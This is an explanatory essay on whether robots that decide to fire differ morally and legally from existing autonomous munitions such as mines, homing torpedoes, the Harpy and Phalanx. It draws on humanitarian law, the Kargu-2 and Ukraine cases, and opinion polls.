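# The taboo against robots that decide to fire, and whether existing munitions are any different

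## What does it mean to let a robot decide to fire?

An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human action. Governments, armies and campaigners define the term slightly differently, and some of their disagreement is about the wording. States have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus. In November 2026 the members met in Geneva to decide whether to open negotiations on binding rules, as Hürriyet Daily News reported in *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026).

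The moral question is older than the diplomacy, since armed forces have for decades used torpedoes that steer themselves and mines that explode with nobody watching. Few people protest against most of these weapons. A robot with a gun and the authority to fire it provokes much stronger feeling, often in people who have never objected to a homing missile. They may have noticed a real difference, or they may never have thought about the missile.

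In a May 2025 video message, *Lethal Autonomous Weapon System ‘Politically Unacceptable, Morally Repugnant and Should Be Banned’*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres condemned machines with "the power and discretion to take human lives without human control". He did so again in Geneva in July 2026, in *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, and added that some decisions "must remain forever human". That August, Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), warned in a joint appeal that the world was close to crossing a moral red line, "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines".

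Palmer Luckey takes the opposite view. He founded Anduril, an American company that makes uncrewed aircraft, submarines and interceptors. In CBS News' *Tech billionaire Palmer Luckey wants to remake the U.S. military*, he said there is "no moral high ground" in making a land mine that cannot tell a school bus full of children from Russian armour. He sees the choice as one between smart weapons and dumb ones. He also argues, in Defence Connect's *No moral high ground in losing autonomous systems war, says Luckey*, that it is decades too late to keep autonomous weapons from being built. People have made devices that strike in their makers' absence for thousands of years, he says, from pit traps to anti-ship mines and missiles that seek out air-defence batteries.

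These are separate arguments, although Luckey treats them as one. Better sensors might keep a mine from blowing up the bus even if nobody had ever built an autonomous weapon before. A long history of traps does not show that they were acceptable.

### The steps of an attack

The phrase "decide to fire" covers several tasks that a person and a machine can divide between them. Paul Scharre, who helped shape the Pentagon's policy on autonomy, lists about ten in *Autonomy, “Killer Robots,” and Human Control in the Use of Force* (2014), and argues that it is meaningless to call a machine autonomous without naming the task. Seven tasks are enough for most purposes.

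| Step | A person does it | A machine does it |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | A lookout sees a ship on the horizon | A radar registers an echo |
| Identify | A pilot recognises an aircraft by eye | A computer classifies the radar return |
| Select | A pilot picks out one aircraft or formation | A loitering munition takes whichever radar switches on below it |
| Decide | A commander judges that this target, here and now, is a proper one to attack | Software checks a sensor reading against conditions that someone set earlier |
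| Fire | A gunner pulls a trigger | A tank's protection system launches an interceptor at an incoming rocket |
| Guide | An operator steers a drone by video link | A torpedo homes on a ship with its own sensor |
| Detonate | A soldier presses a switch | A mine explodes under a passing weight |

Machines took over guidance during the Second World War, and Scharre points out that a munition can hardly hit a moving aircraft or submarine without machine guidance. Machines now do much of the identification too. A pilot who attacks an aircraft beyond visual range never sees it and relies on what the computer reports. The controversy centers on selecting targets and deciding to attack them. ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) treats selecting and attacking as the "critical functions", and the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) still counts a weapon as semi-autonomous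 when machines do most of the other tasks.

A commander deciding whether to fire considers a particular target in particular circumstances, whereas a machine compares a sensor reading with a target profile, the pattern (a radar signal, a heat shape, pressure on a plate) that the weapon treats as a target. Someone has already decided in general terms that the weapon will attack whatever matches the profile, within a certain area and for as long as it is active. According to ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), whoever activates such a weapon cannot determine in advance which person or object it will strike, or when and where. Luckey describes much the same arrangement, with approval, when he speaks of tools that separate the design from the moment of violence. The two sides broadly agree about what happens but disagree about whether the gap between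 the human decision and the strike matters.

Letting a robot decide to fire means setting the conditions for an attack beforehand and leaving the machine to determine when something meets them. This does not require thought, or even artificial intelligence, as Radio Generation's *UN chief calls for ban on autonomous weapons without human control* (2026) notes in summarising the UN's explanation. It adds that many drones are not autonomous weapons, because a person flies them and chooses what they hit.

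Even in a single case, it can be hard to say how much people have left for a weapon to decide. In August 2026 the New York Times reported that a fully autonomous Russian drone had killed three civilians in Ukraine. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University who has called for a ban on autonomous weapons, doubted that label in Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026). On his reading of the report, people had chosen gas tanks as the kind of target and picked the service station to send the drone towards, which left the drone little to decide. The same flight can also be described as a drone finding the tanks and striking them without anyone's approval.

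### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers usually sort weapons by a person's role in the "loop" of sensing, choosing and striking. With a human in the loop, the machine waits for a person to approve each attack. With a human on the loop, it attacks unless a person stops it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene once the weapon is active. Scharre considers most homing missiles to have a human in the loop for target selection, because a pilot has chosen the target even if nobody can call the missile back. Ship-defence systems in their wartime modes have a human on the loop, and naval mines have a human out of the loop.

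The terms are useful, but they explain less than people often assume. In Scharre's example, a mine and a toaster are both simple switches with nobody in the loop, and they differ only in what the switch does. Writers also draw the boundaries between the terms in different places. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, classifies a self-aiming rifle as on the loop when a human selects the target and the rifle times the shot, whereas Scharre would place it in the loop. The entry also classifies the US Navy's Phalanx gun as out of the loop, even though a person can switch it off, because no person can monitor it and react at its speed. It concludes that on-the-loop and out-of-the-loop systems differ in degree rather than in kind.

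That conclusion seems right about supervision. An off switch gives control only to someone who has the time and information to use it, and Scharre concedes that operators may first learn of a malfunction after the system has attacked the wrong thing. Luckey told CBS that all of Anduril's weapons have a "kill switch" with which an operator can intervene. This is an on-the-loop safeguard, which is much weaker than a rule that somebody must approve each attack. At an earlier event, described in UTS's *Virtual reality, autonomous weapons and the future of war*, he said that the company would always keep a human in the loop. That promise is hard to reconcile with the enormous robot forces he predicted the same evening, which people could not pilot one by one.

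### The law of war and the public conscience

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, has no general rule that names autonomous weapons, but three older rules apply to them. Under the rule of distinction, attackers may aim only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians. Under the rule of proportionality, they must not attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Under the rule of precaution, they must do what is feasible to verify the target and spare civilians.

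All three bind people, and the ICRC's 2026 paper argues that they presuppose human judgement in context. The user of an autonomous weapon does not know which strike will occur, so the commander must assess beforehand every strike that could occur, across the whole area and for the whole time the weapon is active. This may be manageable when the target profile describes a warship, which is a military objective by its nature and has a distinctive shape. It is much harder with a farmhouse that has become a command post, or a soldier who dropped his rifle a few seconds ago. The ICRC's worry here is largely about what a generalised profile can capture, so better sensors and software may ease it, at least for some targets. On distinction alone, Luckey's smart mine is plainly better than his dumb one.

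Moral revulsion in itself also has a place in the law. The Martens Clause first appeared in the Hague Conventions of 1899, and states repeated it in the 1977 protocols to the Geneva Conventions. Where no treaty covers a case, it places civilians and combatants under the protection of established custom, "the principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience". Lawyers regard it as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed the treaties, and it means that something is not lawful merely because no treaty forbids it. But they disagree, as the ICRC's 2018 report acknowledges, about whether the clause can itself make a weapon unlawful or is only an ethical guide for those who write new law. Human Rights Watch treats it as a legal test and contends that fully autonomous weapons would breach both humanity and public conscience.

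On either reading, a widespread taboo (a prohibition people follow without weighing the pros and cons each time) carries some weight, and appeals to conscience have preceded weapons bans before, on blinding lasers in 1995 and anti-personnel mines in 1997. But the public that is repelled by armed robots apparently accepts homing missiles. Anyone who appeals to the public conscience has to take both reactions into account, or explain why one of them is a mistake.

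### The continuity argument

In November 2026, Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, said in a statement that a machine must never have the power to decide whether a person lives or dies, because machines cannot understand the value of human life or assess context as people do, and nobody can hold an object to account. Common Dreams quoted the statement in *UN Secretary-General Urges Global Mechanism to Address Threat of 'Killer Robots'*. All three reasons apply equally to a naval mine. What one may call the continuity argument starts from that observation.

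1. Some munitions that most people accept already find and strike targets without anyone's approval of the particular strike.
2. An armed robot that fires on its own differs from them only in degree. It may range further, last longer or recognise more kinds of target.
3. If two weapons differ only in degree, an objection to one is an objection to both.
4. Therefore anyone who objects to the armed robot as such must object to those munitions too, and anyone who accepts the munitions must accept the robot.

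The conclusion links two judgements without settling which one to give up. Luckey keeps the judgement about existing munitions and drops the objection to robots. A critic could equally keep the objection and apply it to the munitions. The ICRC partly takes this approach. It counts mines, certain loitering munitions and the automatic guns that defend ships as autonomous weapons already in service, though not missiles that merely lock on to a target someone defined beforehand, and it wants new limits on the whole class. It also cites the ban on anti-personnel mines, which states first tried to restrict and then prohibited altogether. Luckey's school-bus example supports the critic's position too, since one possible response to a dumb mine as bad as he describes is to stop laying it.

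Scharre objects that if a standard of human control is so strict that widely accepted weapons do not meet it, it almost certainly fails to capture what is new about autonomous ones. That is a fair warning, but acceptance is weak evidence, since armies also accepted anti-personnel mines for a long time. Sparrow grants that a modern anti-tank mine "in a sense, chooses its target", but he finds it hard to get too worried about one. A system like the Terminator choosing whom to attack strikes him as plainly different, so he needs a reason to draw a line somewhere between the two.

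A critic of the argument can deny that homing missiles belong among the munitions of premise 1, because a person chose what they would hit. The critic can also deny that robots differ only in degree, by pointing to the user's ability to foresee what the weapon will strike or by arguing that it is wrong in itself for a machine to choose whom to kill. Premise 3 is also weaker than it looks. Driving at 200 kilometres an hour differs only in degree from driving at 50, yet an objection to driving at 200 is not an objection to driving at 50. A critic who rejects premise 3 then needs to say which quantity matters and roughly where it becomes too much.

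Any reason for treating robots that decide to fire differently from existing munitions must meet three conditions to count as a principled distinction. First, it must be possible to state the reason without naming particular weapons. "Missiles are acceptable and robots with guns are not" only repeats the judgement that needs explaining, and it doesn't help us judge new weapons.

Any distinction between armed robots and munitions must also have moral or legal weight. Whether the machine survives its own attack, for example, separates the two quite cleanly, since a missile destroys itself and a robot can return to be reloaded. But it is hard to see why this should matter to the people under fire, or to a lawyer deciding whether they were lawful targets.

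A principle for deciding which weapons are acceptable must also be applied consistently, even when the result is unwelcome. Suppose someone holds that no weapon may strike a person unless another person has approved that strike. This principle is general, and few would call it trivial. But if its holder excuses mines because armies have always used them, the holder is no longer using the principle to judge weapons. To be consistent, the holder must either give up the principle or condemn mines. Condemning mines would not count against the principle, because some of our present judgements about weapons may well be wrong. Still, a principle becomes harder to accept as the number of judgements it would overturn grows. Many states have already given up one kind of mine. Ruling out nearly every homing missile would be a far greater change, and it would then be reasonable to ask whether the principle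 itself is wrong.

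## How much do existing munitions already decide for themselves?

The continuity argument is right that mines and a few other weapons select their own targets, but most homing missiles do not, at least as crews normally use them. How much the crew controls the choice of target depends mostly on how far the weapon searches, for how long, and what the crew knew when they launched it, and little on the quality of the sensor. A seeker that reacts only to heat or noise may therefore leave the choice almost entirely to the crew or almost entirely to chance.

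### Mines

A land mine's fuse alone determines what sets it off. An anti-personnel mine explodes when somebody pulls a tripwire or puts a few kilograms of weight on its pressure plate. An anti-tank mine usually needs the weight of a vehicle, or the change that a large mass of steel causes in the earth's magnetic field. The soldier who lays the mine chooses the kind of fuse, where to place the mine and when to arm it. After that, nobody decides which vehicle it blows up, and the fuse reacts the same way to a lorry carrying refugees as to one carrying shells.

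Sea mines give the people who lay them more settings. The oldest type explodes when a hull strikes it. Influence mines, which navies have used in large numbers since the Second World War, react to a ship's magnetic field, the noise of its machinery or the change in water pressure as it passes, and often to a combination of these. A delay can keep the mine inert for days after it reaches the seabed. A ship counter can let a set number of vessels pass before the mine can explode, so that a mined channel looks safe. With careful settings a mine will ignore fishing boats, but it can distinguish a warship from a freighter only as far as the two differ in size and sound.

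*An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) observes that both kinds fit the usual definition of an autonomous weapon, but that writers on the subject generally leave them out. The paper's explanation is that a mine is simple and therefore predictable, it does not move, and whoever laid it knows where it is. But that person doesn't know who will be standing there when it explodes, perhaps twenty years later, which is one reason most states have banned anti-personnel mines by treaty.

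### Homing weapons, from FIDO to the air-to-air missile

One of the first homing weapons was the Wren, a German torpedo of the Second World War. It ran straight for 400 metres and then switched on two underwater microphones, which steered it towards the noise of a propeller. Scharre and Horowitz stress that submarine crews found a ship, aimed at it and used the homing to correct their aim, rather than firing into empty ocean in the hope of hitting something. The torpedo would also turn towards other propellers, so crews had orders to dive and keep quiet after firing, and Allied ships began towing noisemakers.

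The American counterpart, FIDO, went into action in 1943 under the cover name Mark 24 mine. An aircraft crew who saw a submarine dive would drop FIDO close to the spot. The torpedo sank to a set depth and circled until its four hydrophones picked up propeller noise, then steered towards the side where the noise was louder. Its battery lasted some ten to fifteen minutes. The crew had chosen a submarine they had seen, but the torpedo had to find it again. If two submarines had been there, it would have steered towards the louder or nearer one, whichever the crew had meant. To keep FIDO from homing on ships, the designers made it go back to circling if it rose to within about 12 metres of the surface.

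The Bat, a glide bomb that the US Navy used against Japanese shipping in 1945, was the more advanced weapon but left less to the machine. The crew picked a ship on their radar screen, locked the bomb's own radar on to the ship's echo and released it. The bomb then followed the echo down while the aircraft turned away. Echoes from a nearby coast could divert it by accident, but it did not search for other targets.

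Heat-seeking air-to-air missiles mostly work like the Bat. The seeker detects the infrared glow of an engine, the pilot fires once it has locked on to the aircraft in front, and the missile chases that aircraft. With semi-active radar homing, the launching side keeps a radar beam on the target and the missile follows the reflection, so the attack usually fails if the beam is switched off. An active radar missile carries its own transmitter, so it doesn't need that beam in the last stretch of its flight.

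Missiles that lock on only after launch are harder to classify. Scharre and Horowitz describe a pilot firing one at an aircraft beyond visual range. The missile flies to a point in space with no data on any particular aircraft, then turns on its seeker and homes on whatever matches its parameters. The pilot relies on tactics and timing to ensure that only the intended aircraft are in the seeker's field of view when it turns on. He may also fire several missiles at a formation without assigning each one to a particular aircraft. So a person does select the target or group, but whether the missile attacks that selection depends on how the pilot uses it. The missile might also home on an airliner that strayed into the seeker's field of view.

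### Weapons sent to an area

Sensor-fused submunitions widen the area within which the machine makes the final choice of target. The American CBU-105 bomb opens in the air and releases ten canisters, each of which releases four spinning discs. A sensor in each disc sweeps the ground below, and when it detects a vehicle, the disc fires a slug of metal down into it. The crew chooses a column of tanks to attack, and the discs determine which tanks to hit. Scharre and Horowitz count this as a human choice of target, because the discs fall within moments and would find nothing unless the crew already knew that tanks were there. That is reasonable for a column in open country, but if a civilian lorry were parked among the tanks, a disc could hit it even though the crew had chosen to attack only the tanks.

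Brimstone, a British missile, can work without a known target. According to *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, the operator assigns the missile an area after assessing whether it contains civilians or friendly forces, and sets limits such as a minimum flight time. The missile flies there, scans the ground with high-resolution radar, and attacks what matches its stored target type, armoured vehicles. Missiles fired together can coordinate so that they don't all strike the same tank. An operator may instead guide the missile with a laser, but when the missile searches an area itself, nobody approves the particular tank it attacks.

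Brimstone is hard to classify as either a homing munition or a weapon that hunts for targets. Scharre and Horowitz argue that a guided munition is useless unless its user knows the specific target, whereas Brimstone's user only needs to be confident about the area. The missile reportedly rejects buses, cars and buildings. But SIPRI also found that target-recognition software in general made many more false detections in bad weather and against cluttered backgrounds, and could not detect whether civilians were near a valid target or whether the target's crew had surrendered. The operator's judgement about the area therefore has to account for much that the missile cannot assess.

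CAPTOR, an American naval mine that entered service in 1979, was a capsule moored in deep water with a homing torpedo inside. When its sensors picked up the sound of a submarine rather than a surface ship, the capsule opened and the torpedo went after the target. The Navy chose the place and the kind of vessel, and CAPTOR's circuits did everything else, perhaps months later. Scharre and Horowitz concede that a mine of this type selects and engages targets on its own, and compare it to a loitering munition. The United States has retired its stock, but Russia and China still had an equivalent, the PMK-2, when they wrote.

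The clearest airborne example is the Harpy, which Israel Aerospace Industries developed to destroy air-defence radars. It flies to a set area, circles there, and dives on a radar that matches its instructions. Radar crews often switch off their radars to avoid attack, so the Harpy has to be able to stay in the air for a long time. *Where to draw the line* (Slijper, 2017), a briefing for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, puts its flight time at nine hours. The users choose the area, the types of radar and sometimes an order of priority, but they don't know which radar the Harpy will hit or whether it will find one.

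An ordinary anti-radar missile may carry a sensor no less sophisticated than the Harpy's. Scharre and Horowitz compare the Harpy with the American HARM, which also homes on radar signals. HARM has a range of 90 kilometres and a speed of more than 1,200 kilometres an hour, so it stays in the air for about four and a half minutes, and a crew has to fire it at a radar they already know about. The Harpy has a range of 500 kilometres at 185 kilometres an hour and, on a cautious estimate, flies for at least 2.7 hours. The extra time lets it search for a target instead of being aimed at one. This supports the continuity argument, since the two weapons differ in degree, but it also shows how much a difference in degree can change the user's part in the attack.

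Armed forces have had doubts about such weapons. The United States, Britain and Germany began developing loitering munitions that could attack without an operator, then cancelled them. SIPRI attributes the cancellations partly to cost and technical problems and partly to controversy over autonomous targeting. The US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to have a weapon it could not control at all times. Israel's newer models, such as the Harop, can keep an operator in the loop, and their users seem to have reserved the fully autonomous mode for attacking radars. An operator reportedly approved Azerbaijan's Harop strikes on Armenian forces in 2016, including one that hit a bus full of volunteers.

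### Defences that fire on their own

Phalanx, the US Navy's last defence against incoming missiles, is a radar-directed gun that can pick a target, open fire and move on to the next. According to SIPRI, its computer checks whether an object is approaching, whether its predicted path would hit the ship, and whether its speed is within set limits. The crew decides when to switch on the automatic mode and can adjust the limits or stop the gun, but does not approve each burst. The ship's gun can also engage fast boats, but its makers limited the land-based version to incoming projectiles, apparently because a mistake on land is more likely to kill bystanders.

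During an attack, crews have even less control over the systems that protect tanks against rockets. One German model reacts in under a thousandth of a second, so the crew can switch it off before or after an attack but cannot intervene during one. More time does not guarantee a better result. In 1988 the crew of the American warship Vincennes, under stress and expecting an attack, mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for a fighter and shot it down, although the ship's computers correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency. Automated systems have also made mistakes, as when Patriot batteries misidentified allied aircraft in 2003.

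The table sets these weapons side by side. The times and areas are approximate, and models vary.

| Weapon | What triggers the attack | Area searched | Time active | Are people the intended target? | Can anyone call it off? | One strike or many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mine | A footstep or tripwire | The spot where it lies | Often years | Yes | No, short of clearing it | One |
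| Anti-tank mine | Heavy weight or magnetic disturbance | The spot where it lies | Often years | No, vehicles | No, short of clearing it | One |
| Sea mine | Contact, magnetism, noise or pressure | The water close by | Months or years | No, ships | Rarely | One |
| FIDO | Propeller noise | Water around the drop point | 10–15 minutes | No, submarines | No | One |
| Bat | Radar echo that the crew selected | None beyond that echo | Minutes | No, ships | No | One |
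| Heat-seeking air-to-air missile | Engine heat | A narrow cone ahead | Usually under a minute | No, aircraft | Usually not | One |
| Radar-homing air-to-air missile | Radar reflection | A cone ahead, sometimes at a distant point | Up to a few minutes | No, aircraft | Sometimes | One |
| CAPTOR | Sound of a submarine | Water around the capsule | Months | No, submarines | No | One |
| Sensor-fused submunitions | Heat and shape of a vehicle | A few hundred metres | Moments | No, vehicles | No | Many, from one bomb |
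| Brimstone, area mode | Radar image of an armoured vehicle | An area that the operator sets | Minutes | No, vehicles | No | One per missile |
| Phalanx, automatic mode | A fast object on course for the ship | A few kilometres around the ship | As long as it is on | No, chiefly missiles and aircraft | Yes, if there is time | Many |
| Harpy | A radar signal | A wide area far from the launcher | Up to nine hours | No, radars | No | One |

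In every row but the first, the intended target is a machine, although its crew may well die with it. The mines and CAPTOR remain active longest, but they stay where someone put them until they are triggered. Phalanx fires repeatedly, but a crew beside it can switch it off. No weapon in the table combines the reach of the Harpy, the repeated fire of Phalanx and the human target of an anti-personnel mine, but an armed robot that patrolled a town and fired at people could.

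The existing weapon closest to a robot that decides to fire is the fixed sentry gun. In 2017 SIPRI knew of three models, the only weapons in its survey whose software recognised human targets. DODAAM, a South Korean manufacturer, designed one of them to do everything from detecting a target to firing without an operator, but prospective buyers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards. According to DODAAM, all its users at the time had set the gun to wait for a person's command.

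### How common are they?

Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries in 2015 with defensive systems that could fire by themselves under human supervision. In one passage they include countries that were still developing such a system, so the number operating one may have been a little lower. Two years later SIPRI found automatic air defences in at least 89 countries, 63 of which had more than one type. SIPRI's count was higher because it used a broader category, which includes long-range missile batteries whose operators may have to approve each launch.

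SIPRI also identified 154 military systems with some automated targeting. Of these, 49 could attack without a person's direct involvement, mostly to protect ships, bases or vehicles from incoming projectiles. Another 50 only helped an operator decide. A further 31 helped an operator decide but might also have been able to fire unaided. The remaining 24 were nearly all unarmed.

In 2016 Heather Roff, then at Arizona State University, surveyed autonomy in deployed systems with funding from the Future of Life Institute. In the institute's account, she describes a database of 284 systems from major manufacturers in the five largest arms-exporting countries: Russia, China, the United States, France and Germany. For each system she recorded which of about 20 capacities it had, such as navigation, homing, target identification and firing. The survey breaks "autonomy" into checkable parts and covers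 homing, whereas SIPRI left guided munitions out of its mapping. But a list of capacities does not show how crews use them, which is what matters for the missile that locks on after launch. Her selection of countries would also exclude Israel, where the Harpy comes from.

All three surveys predate the mass use of drones in Ukraine. A more recent catalogue by Bode of the University of Southern Denmark and a co-author (2023) covers automation in 24 loitering munitions from around the world, but it is a sample and cannot replace a count. SIPRI's figure of 89 countries is best read as a minimum for 2017, and the figure for 2026 is probably higher.

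### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known claim that an autonomous weapon has hunted people concerns the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that dives into its target and explodes. In a report of March 2021, a UN panel of experts on Libya described its use a year earlier, when forces of the government in Tripoli drove back those of the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that Haftar's supply convoys and retreating fighters were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by uncrewed combat aircraft or by "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", and by other loitering munitions. It said the autonomous weapons could attack with no data link to an operator, and called this a "fire, forget and find" capability.

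*Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case by Rešlová, reprints the passage with an analysis by James Vincent of The Verge. The panel did not establish which of the listed weapons carried out which attack, whether any Kargu-2 attacked with its link off, or whether a Kargu-2 killed anybody. It mentioned "significant casualties", which Vincent took to mean Haftar's fighters, but in the panel's text the words seem to refer to anti-aircraft missile systems.

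The experts Vincent consulted disagreed about how much to infer from the report. Zachary Kallenborn thought it "heavily implies" that machine learning had picked targets. Jack McDonald of King's College London accepted that the drone could work this way but did not accept that anyone knew it had, and he pointed out that missiles and howitzers were also used in the same fighting. The drone's manufacturer, STM, had advertised machine-learning software that could deal with vehicles and persons. After the report came out, STM's chief executive denied any autonomous attack and spoke of "a manual operator pressing a button", the EurAsian Times reported. The Turkish official İsmail Demir also denied it, but conceded in TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* that the capability was technically possible.

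The denial proves little, because STM and the Turkish government had obvious reasons to make it. The panel's remark about the data link also proves little, because a drone can operate without a link whether it is searching for a target or someone has already given it one. Kallenborn noted that a Kargu-2 looks exactly the same in either mode, so witnesses on the ground could not have told which it was in. Without the drone's software settings or its operators' testimony, the claim remains unproven.

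### Drones in Ukraine that lose their radio link

The evidence from Ukraine is better, and most of it describes more limited autonomy. Jamming often cuts the link between a drone and its operator shortly before impact, so many Ukrainian drones have a function called target lock. The operator marks a target on the video feed, and software keeps the drone pointed at it even if the signal disappears. УНІАН's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором* relays a Business Insider report in which Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst for a Ukrainian drone regiment, explained the practice and said that every system then on the battlefield still had a person in the loop to a considerable extent. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) likewise reports that people still fly the drones by hand and that neural networks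 take over for the final approach.

In this form the drone does roughly what the Bat did in 1945, with a camera instead of a radar. A person has detected, identified and selected the target and decided to attack it, and the drone guides itself to it. If the link fails, the operator can no longer turn the drone away when a child runs into view. That is a real loss of control, but crews who fire homing missiles have accepted it for decades.

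Ukraine's government says that in Operation Spiderweb, its attack on Russian air bases in June 2025, some drones that lost their signal used artificial intelligence to continue along a planned route, and that their warheads armed themselves on detecting targets. If that is accurate, the planners chose the airfields and the kind of aircraft, but the software may have helped select the individual aircraft. 24 Канал's *Несмотря на то, что россияне подавляют связь* reports that, according to the defence ministry, new technology automates up to 95% of the work of intercepting an enemy drone. The operator still picks the target, which is part of the remaining 5%, so the figure is a poor measure of autonomy.

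Some accounts describe more than target lock. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* said that an operator can guide a drone to the target's area and that, if contact then fails, the drone searches for the target and identifies it on its own. He thought it too early to speak of fully autonomous weapons, and warned that on a 200-kilometre flight an error could endanger friendly troops or civilians. Still, a drone that searches in this way belongs in the same category as Brimstone and the Harpy, even if its operator had a particular vehicle in mind. The Russian drone that reportedly killed three civilians raises the same difficulty.

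The evidence for target lock includes a former operator's detailed account, while the evidence for independent search is mostly general statements by experts and officials. The two functions can use similar equipment, since a camera and processor that can follow a marked lorry can, with different software, look for one that nobody has marked.

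## Do most people oppose weapons that fire on their own, and how firmly?

When pollsters ask a plain question about weapons that fire on their own, more people oppose them than support them. But many opponents change their minds if a researcher tells them that such a weapon would mistake fewer civilians for enemies than one with a human operator. Campaigners cite the opposition as evidence of the "public conscience" in the Martens Clause, so its firmness matters to the legal argument as well as the moral one.

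### The early polls

Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, wanted to know whether the public was as repelled as Human Rights Watch had claimed. In 2013 she asked 1,000 Americans, through the polling company YouGov, how they felt about leaving lethal targeting decisions to machines. She reported on the academic blog Duck of Minerva that 55% opposed the idea, and that nearly 40% of the whole sample chose "strongly opposed". 16% somewhat favoured it, 10% strongly favoured it and 18% were not sure. In a second question, 53% supported the new campaign for a ban.

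Carpenter also asked people to explain their answers in their own words. Many who had ticked "not sure" were wary, including one who feared "the terminator in real life". Supporters most often said the weapons would protect American troops. Opposition was strongest on the far left and the far right, and higher among soldiers, veterans and their families than in the general public. Carpenter found the highest opposition of all among active-duty troops, but they make up well under 1% of American adults, so a sample of 1,000 can have included only a handful.

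Later Ipsos polls, which Human Rights Watch commissioned in several countries, found that about 61% of respondents overall opposed weapons that fire on their own. In the 2020 poll, 66% of opponents agreed that delegating lethal decisions to machines would "cross a moral line", and about 53% that such weapons would be unaccountable. Respondents could evidently agree with more than one reason.

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023), in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, distinguish between contingent and non-contingent objections. A contingent objection depends on the limits of present technology. For example, someone who objects because a drone cannot tell a farmer from a fighter would lose that reason to object if a drone could. A non-contingent objection, such as the belief that machines must not choose whom to kill, would survive any technical improvement. A worry about responsibility is contingent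 if all that matters is that somebody is liable for the harm, but non-contingent if justice requires a culprit who deserves the blame.

A poll that offers people a reason for opposing these weapons shows only that they agree with it. The "moral line" answer sounds like an objection that would hold under any circumstances, but people who choose it might agree just as readily with a complaint about faulty sensors, and the poll cannot show which of the two would change their minds.

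### Horowitz against Carpenter

In 2016 Scharre's co-author Michael Horowitz questioned how much polls of this kind could establish. He asked a new sample of Americans a version of Carpenter's question, but first gave some of them more context. Some read that autonomous weapons would protect American troops, some that the weapons were more effective than the alternatives, and others that they were no more effective. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary. Horowitz concluded that opposition depended on context, and that it was too early to treat that opposition as evidence that the weapons breached the Martens Clause.

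He also thought the plain question was flawed, because people who dislike all weapons will oppose an autonomous one and be counted as opponents of autonomy. Most people haven't thought much about the subject, so some answers may be passing reactions rather than settled opinions.

Carpenter raised three objections on Duck of Minerva. First, she argued that leading questions can produce almost any answer, so the best guide to what people think is what they say without prompting. Second, she complained that Horowitz had tested only assumptions that favoured the weapons, and never the possibility that they would malfunction or kill civilians. Third, she said he had not measured conscience at all. Some people will accept torture if a pollster describes a ticking bomb and assures them that torture works, but their answers show when they will set aside a moral rule for practical reasons, not that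 they have no such rule.

Horowitz replied that he never claimed to measure the public conscience. He left out the unfavourable scenarios because Carpenter had already shown that people opposed the weapons even without them. His own unprompted question also confirmed her result, though by a smaller margin, with 48% opposed, 38% in favour and 15% unsure. Carpenter pointed out that about 50% still opposed the weapons after reading the favourable assumptions. If both sets of figures are right, Horowitz's prompts may have won over mainly undecided people.

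Carpenter's distinction between conscience and expedience is a good one, and it weakens any conclusion drawn from prompts about protecting one's own troops. It matters much less when the prompt is about civilians, because Carpenter herself accepts that supporting autonomous weapons to spare civilians is a moral argument. A respondent who changes sides for that reason is still acting on conscience.

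### Two drones over a village

Rosendorf and colleagues tested that kind of reason in June 2022. They recruited 999 Americans through Prolific, an online survey platform, and described a UN-mandated operation against a suspected Boko Haram training camp in a Nigerian village. The commander could send a remote-controlled drone, whose human pilot would decide what to hit, or an autonomous drone, whose computer program would decide. Either drone would keep UN troops out of danger but might mistake civilians for insurgents. Respondents had to say which one they wanted the commander to use.

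The researchers randomly assigned people to five groups and gave four of the groups extra information about the risk, presented as data from previous operations. They kept the stated risks fairly low so that the strike would not seem indiscriminate, whichever drone carried it out.

| Group | Extra information | People | Chose the autonomous drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | None | 216 | 7% |
| Equal risk | Both drones are equally likely to misidentify civilians | 202 | About 13% |
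| Equal risk, with accountability | The same, and officers will answer for any unlawful killing of civilians | 189 | Roughly the same as for equal risk |
| Unequal risk | The remote-controlled drone is modestly more likely to misidentify civilians | 188 | About 61% |
| Highly unequal risk | The remote-controlled drone is much more likely to misidentify civilians | 204 | About 66% |

The 7% is the researchers' figure. The other percentages are estimates calculated from that rounded figure and the article's odds ratios, so they could be off by a few points. Odds compare the number of people who chose the autonomous drone with the number who did not, so 7% means odds of 7 to 93. The odds in the equal-risk group were 2.011 times as high, or about 14 to 93, which is 13%. The odds in the unequal-risk group were 10.24 times those in the equal-risk group. The further rise in the last group (an odds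 ratio of 1.241) was small enough that it could be due to chance.

The first increase, from 7% to about 13%, suggests that some people in the control group had assumed the autonomous drone was more dangerous. Rosendorf and colleagues found support for this in a separate survey, which gave the control group's scenario to another 300 Americans and asked them to estimate the risks. These respondents put the risk of misidentification at around 55% on average for the autonomous drone and 37% for the remote-controlled one. Most people in the original control group who preferred the remote-controlled drone also gave reasons related to mistakes. One wrote that a real person "could probably better identify innocent civilians".

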